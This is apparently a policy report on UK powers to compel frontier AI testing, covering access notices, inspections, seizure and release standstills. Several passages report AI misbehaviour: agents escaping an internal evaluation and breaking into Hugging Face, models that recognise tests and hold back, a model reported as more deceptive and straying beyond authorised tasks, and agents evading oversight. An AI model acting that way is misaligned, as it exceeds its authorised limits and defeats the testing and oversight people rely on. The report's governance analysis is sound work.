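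A notice that only told the example developer to "provide access to the model" would leave each term open to dispute. The authority should first specify which model it means, because developers keep several versions at once. It wants the version intended for release, with the safeguards off and the reasoning visible. The company can identify that version with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them.

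The notice should then specify how long the testers need access, with the period starting when they can use the model properly. If the two weeks started when the company sent a password, and the connection didn't work until four days later, the testers would have only ten days, even though the company had refused nothing. If the notice went out on the first day and required working access by the fifth, the tests would finish by the nineteenth, leaving two days to discuss the results.

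The notice also needs to specify how much computing power the developer must provide. Suppose the authority plans 10,000 test runs and the developer's system allows 500 a day. The tests would take 20 days, and by then the developer would be about to launch. The European regulation lets the Commission set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. Parliament would also have to decide who pays. Companies pay for most skilled person reports, and the developer could reasonably pay to run its own model up to a limit stated in the notice. The authority would pay for anything beyond that limit.

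Security terms should depend on what could leak. The authority could run its tests on the developer's computers, use a small number of vetted staff, and keep any usable attack instructions off its own systems. It could fine-tune the open-weight variant on the same computers, and the developer could delete the altered model afterwards. In return, the developer should accept that it can't read the authority's questions as they come in.

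Testers also need help from people who know the model. Without it, they may not know which settings give the best performance or that a particular tool is broken, and a poor score might then reflect their own mistakes. The notice should require the developer to provide an engineer who can answer testers' questions within hours, and to share the methods its own staff use to get the best results. It is harder to make a company volunteer information, so one that resents the notice could answer every question correctly but leave out useful details that testers didn't ask about.

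The authority should also say what it will do with the results. The developer needs to know about a serious weakness quickly enough to fix it, but if it receives all the test questions, it can train the model to pass them without making it any safer. The authority could instead give it a description of each weakness and a few examples. The notice should say whether the authority may share the findings with other governments or use them as evidence against the company, because a developer will want its lawyers present if the findings might be used in court.

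### When the model changes or notices the test

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. If the authority waits for the final version, it may have no time to test it, and if it starts earlier, the results may not apply to the version the public gets. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). The example developer could do the same. The authority would run its full set of tests on the early version and repeat the most worrying ones on the final version.

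The fingerprint would reveal any change to the weights, but not whether the change mattered. A developer might spend the last week making the model more polite or teaching it to write better code, and only the second is likely to affect its hacking ability. The developer should therefore have to describe each change. It can also make a model more capable without changing the weights, by giving the model new tools or letting it work on a problem for longer. So the notice should cover the tools as well as the model, and the authority should be able to require access again after release if either changes substantially.

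Some of the danger arises long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is sound, since the agents escaped during an internal evaluation. To prevent such incidents, Parliament would have to let the authority test models that a developer uses only internally.

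Apollo's other worry is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. A model that breaks into a realistic test network has still shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have held back. A test of whether the model would deceive its users is even harder to interpret, because good behaviour may only show that it recognised the test.

Deeper access helps testers check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. They can search its written reasoning for signs of suspicion, although a model may suspect a test without writing that down. If they can inspect and alter its internal state, as the European regulation allows, they can look for activity linked to suspicion, try to suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also study records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, where it had less reason to suspect a test.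 None of these methods is reliable enough to prove that a model is safe, so the authority should treat a clean result as weaker evidence than a bad one.

### The case for compulsion

The argument for a power to compel access starts from the claim that some frontier models could help people do serious harm. Few people would deny this after two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

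The case for access notices also depends on outsiders finding things that developers miss, and there is some evidence that they do. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a strong incentive to find them first. But it gave METR access voluntarily, so the episode supports outside testing more than it supports compulsion.

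A legal power is necessary only if companies also withhold access often enough to matter. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let the British institute test their models before release, months after they had agreed to such tests at Sunak's AI summit. Access improved after that. By 2025 OpenAI was reporting work with both the British and American institutes, although METR said it had been given relatively little time with o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. The missing Mythos 5.1 and the lapse of September 2026 came next, and within weeks AISI had returned and there were new arrangements for METR and the other assessors.

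Developers now give outsiders more access than any British statute has required, which is a fair argument against compulsion. But developers choose who tests, what they test and when. An offer of three days' access with the safeguards on would be consistent with the record since 2024.

The last step, that a legal duty would produce access that goodwill would not, is the least certain. Reynolds fears that it would produce less, and a developer that obeys grudgingly may also give testers less help than a willing one. The authority could reduce the risk of grudging help by serving a notice only when a company has refused access or offered too little, which would leave the voluntary arrangements in place for everyone else. It would also need a way to delay the model's release during testing, or the developer could comply slowly and release the model before the tests were finished.

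The European Commission's power to demand a model should provide evidence about Reynolds's fear, since it applies to the same American companies and carries much larger fines than a British law might. If a developer hands over a model the Commission demands, the threat to leave Britain over a similar demand will be less convincing. If the developer withdraws the model from Europe instead, Britain could expect the same treatment, since its market is much smaller.

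## Entry, inspection and seizure

When the example developer receives a notice, its own staff decide where to look and what to send. If the testing authority suspects they have left out a bad result, a second notice would go to the same people. Powers of entry let officials go and look for themselves.

Entry means going onto a company's premises. Inspection means examining what is there and, usually, asking staff about it. An audit is a planned check of whether a company is meeting its legal duties, and it may include a visit. A power of search lets officials look for things nobody has shown them, and a power of seizure lets them take those things away.

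Regulators generally need a warrant to search. A judge or magistrate grants it for particular premises after hearing why officials are suspicious, and the company usually learns of the warrant when the officials arrive. A regulator can authorise its own staff to carry out an ordinary inspection, but they rely on the occupier to let them in. A company that refuses may face a penalty.

### Health and safety inspectors

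Inspectors who enforce the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 have some of the strongest powers of any British regulator, and they need no warrant. Section 20 lets them enter a workplace at any reasonable time, or at any time if they think the situation may be dangerous. They can bring equipment, a police officer if they expect serious obstruction, and anyone else their authority has approved. A testing authority with the same power could bring an outside evaluator such as METR.

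Once inside, inspectors can take photographs and samples, copy documents, and order the company to leave a machine or a room undisturbed until they have examined it. If an object or substance seems to have caused danger or to be likely to, inspectors can have it dismantled or tested and keep it for as long as the examination or a court case requires. A manager who is present can ask to watch the test.

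Inspectors can also question anyone who may know something relevant, and make that person sign a declaration that the answers are true. Prosecutors can't use the answers against the person who gave them. This protection is simpler and more generous than the one in the Online Safety Act, and an engineer who had made a mistake might speak more freely because of it.

Under section 25, an inspector who finds something that poses an imminent danger of serious injury can seize it and make it harmless, by destroying it if necessary, without a court's approval. The inspector must then write a report on the circumstances and give the company a copy. Inspectors also have a separate power to stop a dangerous activity with a prohibition notice.

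An inspector can often recognise a workplace danger easily, such as a saw with no guard or a leaking gas cylinder. In the example, the authority needs two weeks of tests to learn whether the new model is dangerous, so an inspector could seldom justify disabling it on the day of a visit. The 1974 Act itself is unlikely to cover models. It defines a substance as a solid, liquid, gas or vapour, and a court would probably hesitate to call a file of numbers an "article".

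### Visits and searches by the CMA and Ofcom

Section 27 of the Competition Act 1998 lets CMA officers enter business premises without a warrant when investigating a suspected breach of competition law. They must normally give two working days' notice, but they can arrive unannounced if they suspect that the occupier took part in the breach. They can ask for documents and explanations and take copies, but they can't search for documents themselves.

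To do that, they need a warrant under section 28 from the High Court or the Competition Appeal Tribunal. The CMA must have reasonable grounds to suspect, for example, that the company has failed to produce documents it was ordered to produce, or that it would destroy documents if asked for them. Officers can then use reasonable force to enter, search, take copies and, in some circumstances, remove the originals for up to three months.

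Both sections cover electronic information that is "accessible from the premises". An email on a server in Ireland counts if someone in the London office can open it. That wording would be very useful to a testing authority, because a developer's London staff can probably read many records that the company stores in America.

Ofcom's powers are in Schedule 12 of the Online Safety Act. Its officers don't need a warrant to enter and inspect UK premises that a company uses to provide a regulated service, but they must give at least seven days' notice. Ofcom can also send an audit notice. The company must then let Ofcom's auditors in, show them documents and equipment, let them watch the service operate, and make staff available for interview. Ofcom doesn't need to suspect a breach to order an audit, since it can use one to assess the risk of a breach. It needs a warrant from a magistrate, or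 a sheriff in Scotland, to search and seize.

Seven days' notice is reasonable for a routine audit but too long just before a launch, and it would give anyone who wanted to hide evidence time to delete it. A testing law could keep the seven-day period for routine audits and let officials inspect with little or no notice when a release is near.

### Inspectors who stay

Nuclear regulators assign inspectors to a site for years. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation gives each licensed site its own inspector, who visits regularly and gets to know the staff and the equipment. The American regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. The owner must give them an office and the same access as its own employees, and must not warn staff that an inspector has arrived. These inspectors stay at a plant for at most seven years, partly so that they don't grow too close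 to the people they inspect.

METR's team at Anthropic has similar access by agreement, but Anthropic could presumably end it. A resident inspector with a legal right to stay could follow a model for months before its release. That would ease the problem of the 21 days, because the inspector would already know which tests the company had run and which results had worried its staff. The inspector might also notice a dangerous incident during an internal evaluation, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

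A resident inspector would be harder to place at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. A British nuclear plant has a fixed site in Britain, but the example developer trains its models in the United States. An inspector in its London office might spend most days among sales staff and a few researchers. Parliament can't station a British official in California without the agreement of the company and probably the US government.

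### The AI agent clause

In autumn 2026 the government added a clause on AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause is the closest Britain has come to giving inspectors powers over advanced AI, and commentators disagree about its scope.

The Bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as electricity companies and hospitals, to protect their computer networks. The regulations already let inspectors enter an operator's premises, take statements, and run tests or order the operator to run them. A minister explained in the Lords debate of 14 July, reproduced by Westminster Brief, that the Bill extends the rules to large data centres, companies that manage big flows of electricity to smart appliances, and large and medium-sized firms that run other organisations' IT. These companies come under the rules if they provide services in the UK,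 wherever they are established, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

That list did not include AI developers, and some peers wanted to add them. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) lists their August proposals. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, wanted the definition of a regulated digital service to include "an AI product or service". Another of her amendments would have required AISI to approve such products before anyone in Britain could use them.

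Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, also proposed a last-resort power to shut down data centres and widely used AI systems if one of them contributed to a security failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Ministers could have given officials the power to close premises and turn off systems. Operators would have had to install equipment for carrying out a shutdown order and practise using it. The proposed power is close to a health and safety inspector's power to make a dangerous object harmless, but the threshold for using it is much higher.

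The Lords debated the Bill in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Peers can't vote in Grand Committee, so a single objection is enough to stop an amendment. That month, the government refused to bring AI vendors into the Bill.

The government's position shifted within weeks. On 12 October, Narayan told MPs that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Cabinet Office said the same day that ministers would look at how to protect essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight, and how operators could report near misses. It promised to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators.

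Ministers tabled their amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, and reports that further regulations and consultation will follow. The same package limited information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. The Lords agreed to the clause on 26 October.

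The clause deals with AI agents that escape human oversight or control. It allows for inspectors, tests, interviews and penalties, and applies to the operators that the Bill regulates. Ministers will define the main terms later, in regulations, and what the clause covers will depend heavily on those definitions. For example, if a hospital's AI agent deleted backups to free up storage space, a broad definition of losing control would cover the deletion, but under a narrow one it might count as an ordinary software fault.

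### Does the clause reach AI companies anywhere?

Two days before the Lords agreed to the clause, Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. In Smith's view, ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect the companies, test their platforms and make them test their models. The government's factsheet describes the clause as narrow.

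Smith's argument depends on the Bill's rules for critical suppliers. If an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer might come under the Bill as one of its critical suppliers, even if the developer is American. Smith is right that being based abroad doesn't exempt a developer. But under the Bill as introduced, a regulator has to designate each critical supplier individually. The supplier must provide goods or services directly to a regulated organisation, and a failure in the supplier's own systems must be capable of disrupting an essential service in a way that significantly affects the economy or daily life.

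Most uses of AI would fail that test. If an electricity company's staff use the example developer's model to draft letters, the power supply continues when the model goes down. But if an agent built on the model controls part of the grid, the regulator would have a good case for designation. Smith also applies the argument to open-weight models, where it is weaker. An energy company that downloads free weights from a public website may have no dealings with the developer, so it is hard to say that the developer supplies the company directly.

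The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Byrne, apparently did not think the clause gave such a sweeping power. In the report it agreed on 10 November, two weeks after the Lords had accepted the clause, the committee still listed access to models among the missing statutory powers. It also wrote that the firms behind most of the most advanced models were outside Britain's jurisdiction.

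The factsheet's description therefore seems more accurate for now. But regulations could widen the clause's effect, and Smith's complaint about scrutiny has some merit. The two Lords committees that examine delegated powers and constitutional questions had reported on the Bill in July, three months before the clause existed. MPs could consider the clause when the Bill returned to the Commons on 24 November, but debates on Lords amendments are usually short. Inspectors can't use the new powers until ministers have made the regulations.

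Smith also warns that regulation delays British access to new models, citing research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. The UK had no frontier testing law when its delays happened, so they aren't evidence of the effect such a law would have. But they give some support to Reynolds's worry about access, because they show that developers sometimes treat Britain differently from the United States.

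The clause's main weakness for a testing regime is timing. It covers agents that regulated operators use, and no operator is using the example developer's new model yet. An inspector could investigate after an agent had caused trouble at a power station but would have no right to examine the model during the 21 days before its release.

### What inspectors could do to a model

Parliament wrote most inspection powers for physical things. Some of them transfer to AI more easily than others.

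| Power | In a factory | For a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | Walk up to the machine | Log in from an office, because the computers may be abroad |
| Leave undisturbed | Tape off the machine | Forbid the company to change or delete a version of the model and its logs |
| Take a sample | Fill a bottle from a drum | Record the model's answers, or preserve a copy of the whole model |
| Test | Run the machine under load | Give the model hacking tasks with its safeguards off |
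| Seize | Carry the machine away | Take laptops and papers, while the weights stay where they are |
| Make harmless | Disable or destroy the machine | Cut off access to the model, or delete every copy |

An inspector can't test a model from a small part of its weights, the way a chemist can test a drum of solvent from a spoonful, because that part would do nothing on its own. A sample of the weights therefore has to be a complete copy, with all the security risks of holding one. Sampling the model's answers is much safer, but it only shows how one version behaved with particular settings and tools.

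Under health and safety law, inspectors who take away a dangerous substance to examine it must, if practicable, leave a marked portion with the company, which can then do its own analysis. A testing authority could achieve the same by ordering the developer to preserve, unchanged, the version the authority had tested. Both sides would keep the model's fingerprint, the settings and the transcripts. If they disagreed about a result, either could ask for the test to be rerun on the same model.

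Seizure is harder because a British warrant has no force in the US, where the example developer's weights might be held in a Virginia data centre. American authorities might agree to help, but British officials could hardly count on that within 21 days, because the US government reportedly asked developers to withhold their models from AISI in September.

A developer's London office would not automatically give a regulator access to documents held abroad. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office handed a demand for documents to an executive of KBR, an American engineering company, who had come to London for a meeting. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the statute behind the demand did not cover documents that a foreign company held abroad, because Parliament had not clearly said that it did. KBR's American parent had no office of its own in Britain. A developer whose London office belonged to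 a separate British subsidiary could make a similar argument about its parent, so a testing law should state plainly that it covers material abroad.

Even clear wording has practical limits. An inspector could tell an engineer in London to download the weights, but developers guard their weights closely, so the engineer may be able to use the model but not copy it. If the US government had restricted exports of the model, as it did with Mythos over the summer, the engineer might also break American law by obeying.

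If a model runs in a British data centre, officials can reach the computers, but the data centre's owner often rents space to other companies and may not know what is on their machines. Removing a rack of computers could also cut off a bank or hospital that shares them. The authority would usually do better to order the developer to preserve the model where it is.

### A visit to the London office

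Suppose the example developer responds to the information notice on the third day, saying it has never tested the new model with its safeguards removed. On the fourth day, an employee in London tells the authority that the developer has run such a test, and that the model broke into a well-defended test network.

With powers like those of a health and safety inspector, officials could enter the company's office that afternoon, question the employee's colleagues and order the company not to touch the test records. But they would be relying on staff to show them the right files. If the company had lied once, officials might want to search for the files themselves.

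The testing authority would ask a judge for a search warrant on the same grounds as the CMA. The employee's account gives it reason to suspect that the company has withheld a document it was told to produce. With the warrant, the authority could copy laptops, internal messages and any test logs that staff could open from London, including logs stored in America. Privileged legal advice would probably be mixed in with these files. The Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 lets listed regulators take mixed material away, sort it elsewhere and return what they had no right to keep. A testing authority would need to be on the list to use this power.

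The company's headquarters could defeat much of this by cutting off the London office's access as soon as officials walked in. The order to preserve records should therefore bind the whole company and forbid it from reducing the access London staff had when officials arrived. Some developers might respond by giving their London staff less access beforehand or by moving researchers abroad. That is a reason to search only where the authority suspects concealment, and to use notices for everything else.

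If the search went well, the authority would have the hacking result by about the end of the first week. It might then need only a few days with the model, instead of two weeks, to confirm the result. If officials found nothing, they would know no more about what the model could do, and the company would still be free to release it on day 21.

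## Delaying a release until testing is done

In every version of the dispute so far, the example developer can still release its model on day 21, whatever the testing authority has found. A standstill would remove that option. It is a period during which a company may not take a step, such as releasing a model, while an authority examines it. A standstill would also strengthen the authority's other powers, because a developer that answered a notice slowly would delay its own launch.

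Companies in Britain already have to wait for official permission before they buy a defence supplier or open a bank. The rules differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof and what happens if officials miss the deadline.

### Four ways to make a developer wait

Parliament could choose one of four designs or combine them. The strictest is pre-clearance, which makes a step unlawful until an authority approves it.

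| Design | What delays the release | Who has to make the case | If the authority stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify and wait | A fixed period after the developer announces its plans | The authority, if it wants more time | The developer may release when the period ends |
| Call-in | A decision to examine that particular model | The authority, which needs grounds for choosing it | The developer may release whenever it likes |
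| Pre-clearance | The law itself, until the authority approves | The developer, which must show that the model meets a standard | The release stays unlawful |
| Emergency hold | An urgent order against one release | The authority, which needs evidence of serious danger | No hold begins, and an existing one expires |

A testing body may well fail to respond in time, because testing bodies are small. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, found this weakness in a proposed US notify-and-wait framework. The framework would require models to be evaluated before release by CAISI, AISI's American counterpart. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

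Under pre-clearance, the developer has to wait if officials are slow. If the authority had too few testers, it would hold up harmless models along with dangerous ones. Call-in makes better use of scarce testers, who can skip a model that is clearly weaker than those already on sale. But officials can only call in a release they know about, so the developer would also need a duty to notify them. An emergency hold is the least intrusive design, but it is also the easiest to use too late, because officials may not have evidence of serious danger until hours before the launch.

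### How ministers screen takeovers

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine a purchase that might endanger national security, and block it if necessary. It is the best British model for a testing law because it combines a compulsory notice, a call-in power and a temporary hold, but its deadlines are far too long.

Anyone who wants to take more than 25 per cent of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI, must notify the minister first. Once the minister accepts the notice, officials have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. The assessment lasts up to 30 working days, and the minister can extend it by another 45, or by more if the buyer agrees. Most other deals need no notice, but the minister can still call them in, even after completion.

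The minister has to make a stronger case at each stage. To call in a deal, the minister needs only a reasonable suspicion that it may create a risk to national security. To add the 45 days, the minister must reasonably believe that there is such a risk. To make a final order, which blocks the deal or imposes conditions, the minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the risk exists, and must consider the order necessary and proportionate. Even then, the minister doesn't need to show that harm will probably follow. A testing law should also require proof of the risk rather than of probable harm, because a 5 per cent chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon is a serious risk, even though the harm is unlikely.

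The Act puts the burden of proof on the minister and requires a decision before each deadline, but a missed deadline doesn't count as approval. If a buyer completes a deal without the approval it needs, the deal is void, so in law the buyer never gained control. Parliament could likewise put the burden of proof on the minister for AI releases without treating a missed deadline as approval.

During an assessment, the minister can also make an interim order to stop the parties from doing anything that would undermine it, such as handing over trade secrets. The order can cover what a foreign company does abroad if the company carries on business in the UK. Breaching the order is a crime, but the minister can instead fine a business up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or £10 million if that is higher. For the example developer, the maximum would be £1 billion.

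Voiding a transaction works for shares because a court can treat the buyer as never having owned them. It would do little about a released model. Parliament could void the developer's contracts with its British customers, but anyone who had already used the model to write attack software would still have the software. A testing law would have to rely on orders and penalties instead.

The existing Act is poorly suited to delaying a model release, though ministers could perhaps use it to block a licence to one worrying customer. It covers the acquisition of assets as well as companies, and its examples of assets include software and algorithms. Someone gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it more than before. On a literal reading, a British bank that licensed the developer's model might have gained control of it, and the minister could call in the licence. But each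 customer's licence would be a separate event, and the Act exempts individuals who acquire software for private use.

### A year of screening

Officials received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Of these, 1,135 were compulsory, 147 were voluntary and 42 were requests for retrospective approval. The law firm Bristows reports that ministers called in 54 of the 1,220 notified deals they reviewed (4.4 per cent), and six deals that nobody had notified. Those 60 call-ins led to nine final orders, of which one prohibited a deal and eight imposed conditions, according to White & Case's *UK FDI*. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* records 17 final orders the year before.

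Ministers delayed more than a thousand deals to block one and attach conditions to eight. Most of the deals cleared review within the first 30 working days, and buyers could plan for the wait, so the delays were less wasteful than they might seem. This suggests that a compulsory notice can work without becoming a general ban.

Enforcement is also fairly lenient. Officials identified 42 possible offences of completing a deal without approval and imposed no penalties, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. Ministers can approve a harmless deal afterwards or order the buyer to sell, so leniency makes sense there. It would make less sense for the open-weight variant of the example developer's model, because nobody could recall the copies once people had downloaded them.

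Defining what companies must notify has been difficult. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that the government plans to narrow the compulsory category for AI. A testing law would face the same problem, although far fewer companies develop frontier AI than use AI.

### The Facebook order

Under UK merger law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) chooses which mergers to call in for review. Companies generally don't have to notify it of a merger or wait for its approval, but section 72 of the Enterprise Act 2002 lets it order them to stop combining their businesses while it investigates. To make such an order, the CMA needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that a merger has happened or is under way.

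Facebook bought Giphy, a library of short looping animations, in May 2020, and the CMA made a hold order the following month. The order required Facebook to run Giphy separately and to report regularly on whether it was complying. Facebook narrowed the scope of its reports despite repeated warnings. The CMA considered this deliberate and in October 2021 fined Facebook £50 million for it, plus £500,000 for twice changing its chief compliance officer without consent. The total was about seven hours of Facebook's revenue. The CMA later made the company sell Giphy.

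Most of that fine punished Facebook for failing to show that it was obeying the order. A hold on the example developer's model would need a similar reporting duty. Without one, the company could delay its public launch while quietly supplying the model to its biggest customers. The company could confirm each day which customers, partners and staff had access, in a statement signed by a senior manager.

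The CMA could wait 16 months before fining Facebook because Facebook still had a separate business to sell. A developer that breached a hold on release could do all the damage in one afternoon, so the authority would need to be able to go to court the same day.

### Permission first

Financial regulation uses pre-clearance. Section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids anyone from carrying on a regulated activity, such as taking deposits, without authorisation or an exemption. Applicants must satisfy the regulators that they have adequate resources and suitable managers, among other things. The Act has given the regulators six months to decide on a complete application, and in 2025 ministers said they would cut this to four. If the regulators miss the deadline, the firm still can't start the regulated activity.

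Under the same Act, when someone wants to buy control of a firm that is already authorised, the regulators have 60 working days to decide, not counting pauses for more information. If they do nothing in that time, section 189 treats them as having approved the purchase. A new bank that the regulators don't yet know must instead wait for their decision, however long it takes.

Financial authorisation mainly covers the firm, so an authorised bank can launch a new savings account without seeking approval again. Parliament could apply the same approach to AI by requiring developers to have their safety process approved once and then only give notice of each model. That would be less burdensome than requiring approval for every model, but an established developer can still train a model with dangerous abilities it didn't expect.

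American politicians are now considering whether to require approval for each model before its release. President Trump's order of June 2026 created only a voluntary 30-day review window, with no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

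*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three rival US bills: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The SAFE AI Act would also give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

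None of these bills is law, and developers are lobbying for other versions. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Still, the bills weaken Reynolds's claim that a testing duty would make Britain an outlier. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, American developers would have to seek approval at home whatever Britain did.

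### A clock that could work

The takeover deadlines would be too long for AI releases. Thirty working days is six weeks, and the full 105 working days is 21 weeks. The first 30 days also don't start until the minister accepts the notice, which took an average of 11 working days last year, according to Goodwin. The example developer's 21 days contain 15 working days, so at that average its launch date would pass shortly after the notice was accepted.

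Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. The independent tester Artificial Analysis counted it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, a developer would release 12 models during one full 21-week assessment. It would release about 30 in a year, and testing each for two weeks would take one team 60 weeks. Four such developers would need almost five teams working all year. Not all of these models would be frontier models, so the authority should be able to clear the weaker ones quickly.

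A 28-day standstill looks workable. The developer would submit a notice with its own test results on day 1, and the authority would decide by day 3 whether to call the model in. On the access notice's timetable, the tests would finish by day 19. That would leave nine days for the testers to report, for the developer to fix any problems they found, and for both to check that the fixes worked. The example developer is 21 days from launch, so it would have to wait an extra week. It could avoid that delay for its next model by submitting the notice a week earlier.

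If the tests suggested a serious danger, the authority could extend the standstill once, by up to 14 days. It would need to meet a higher standard for the extension than for the call-in, as ministers do with takeovers. The company would need a fast way to challenge an extension before a judge. By day 42, the authority would have to allow the release, attach terms to it or prohibit it. The whole process would take no longer than the first stage of takeover screening.

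Both sides could try to manipulate such a clock. Under the takeover rules, the clock stops while officials wait for an answer to an information notice. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the government is using these notices more often, and that they can considerably extend a deal's timetable. An authority that was running late could send a trivial question to gain a week. A testing law could let the clock stop only when the company had missed a deadline or failed to provide the access it owed. It could also treat a company's notice as accepted after two working days unless officials had listed what was missing.

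If the authority has not responded by day 28, the company should be allowed to release the hosted model, because it can still switch the model off if the authority finds a problem in the fifth week. For the open-weight variant, the release could stay unlawful if the authority misses the deadline, but the developer would have the right to ask a judge to order a decision. Waiting a day too long only delays the developer by a day, while releasing a dangerous model a day too early makes it permanently available to the public.

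### When an update should restart the clock

If every change restarted a 28-day waiting period, a developer that changed its model once a week could never release it. Urgent security fixes would also have to wait. But if no change restarted the waiting period, the developer could submit a mediocre version, pass the tests and upgrade the model the next day.

Other proposals distinguish significant changes from minor ones. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the British campaign group ControlAI, would automatically approve applications of a licensed model if they brought no significant increase in capability. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, and counts "any subsequent substantial modification" towards it (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to an update's significance,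 since new tools can make a model better at hacking with hardly any extra training.

It would be better to ask whether a change could plausibly increase the dangers the authority had tested for. The developer would describe the change, rerun the relevant tests and send the results. The authority would have two working days to object. If it objected, it would repeat only the affected tests instead of starting a new 28-day period. The developer could immediately release changes that only strengthened the safeguards, and notify the authority afterwards.

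The developer should compare each update with the last version the authority fully tested, not with the previous update. Ten improvements in hacking ability might each look trivial but together produce a very different model.

### Is the delay worth it?

Tests can find problems that justify delaying a release, but two weeks of testing will often be inconclusive, because a low score may only mean that the model recognised the test. Since nobody can prove that a model is safe, an inconclusive result could block a harmless model indefinitely under pre-clearance, whereas a 28-day clock would usually let the model through. For hosted models, wrongly allowing a release seems a better risk than wrongly blocking one, because most releases have not caused a catastrophe and the company can act on later evidence.

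Delaying a release also helps only if the danger begins at release or becomes much harder to contain then. This is plainly true of open weights, but less true of a hosted model, which can cause harm while only the developer's staff are using it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. ARI (2026), an American campaign group, joined other organisations in September in asking the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI Act would require tests at both points, and ControlAI wants developers to need a licence before they begin large-scale training. A delay that applies only to release might encourage a developer to use a risky model internally for longer. That is a good reason to add a duty covering internal use, but there is still a case for checking a model before millions of people get it.

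Parliament needs to compel delays because developers do not always wait when they should. In September 2026, OpenAI chose to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The episode shows that a leading developer can survive a delay of several weeks, which weakens the commercial objection to a standstill. OpenAI also applied its own standards without a statute, but it chose the tests and the pass mark, and another company with the same results might have released the model.

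Delay also harms the public. A model that can find weaknesses in a hospital's network can help the hospital fix them, and a month's wait leaves those weaknesses open to attackers who have other tools. The authority could reduce this harm by letting vetted defenders use the model during the standstill. Developers already do something similar when they offer their most capable cyber models only to selected organisations. The developer's loss would be modest if the delay affected only Britain. Its entire British revenue for two weeks is about £23 million, and it would lose much less than that because customers would keep paying for its existing models.

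The case for a UK-only delay is weakest on preventing misuse, because criminals abroad could use the hosted model against British targets from day 21 while British companies waited. The delay would still keep an untested model out of British businesses and public services for a few more weeks, and would give officials time to warn likely victims. It would achieve almost nothing for the open-weight variant, since anyone in Britain could download a copy from a foreign website.

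Smith's warning that regulation delays British access to new models rested on *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a Centre for the Governance of AI study of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of these in the UK, or about 26 models. The study tentatively attributes most of the British and European delays to regulation, mainly data protection law, so Reynolds is right that companies sometimes hold models back because of the law.

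The same study supports him less than the headline figure suggests. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on a capabilities index. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Britain. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle than regulation. A standstill could still have a bigger effect, because it would delay every model the authority called in unless the developer gave notice early enough.

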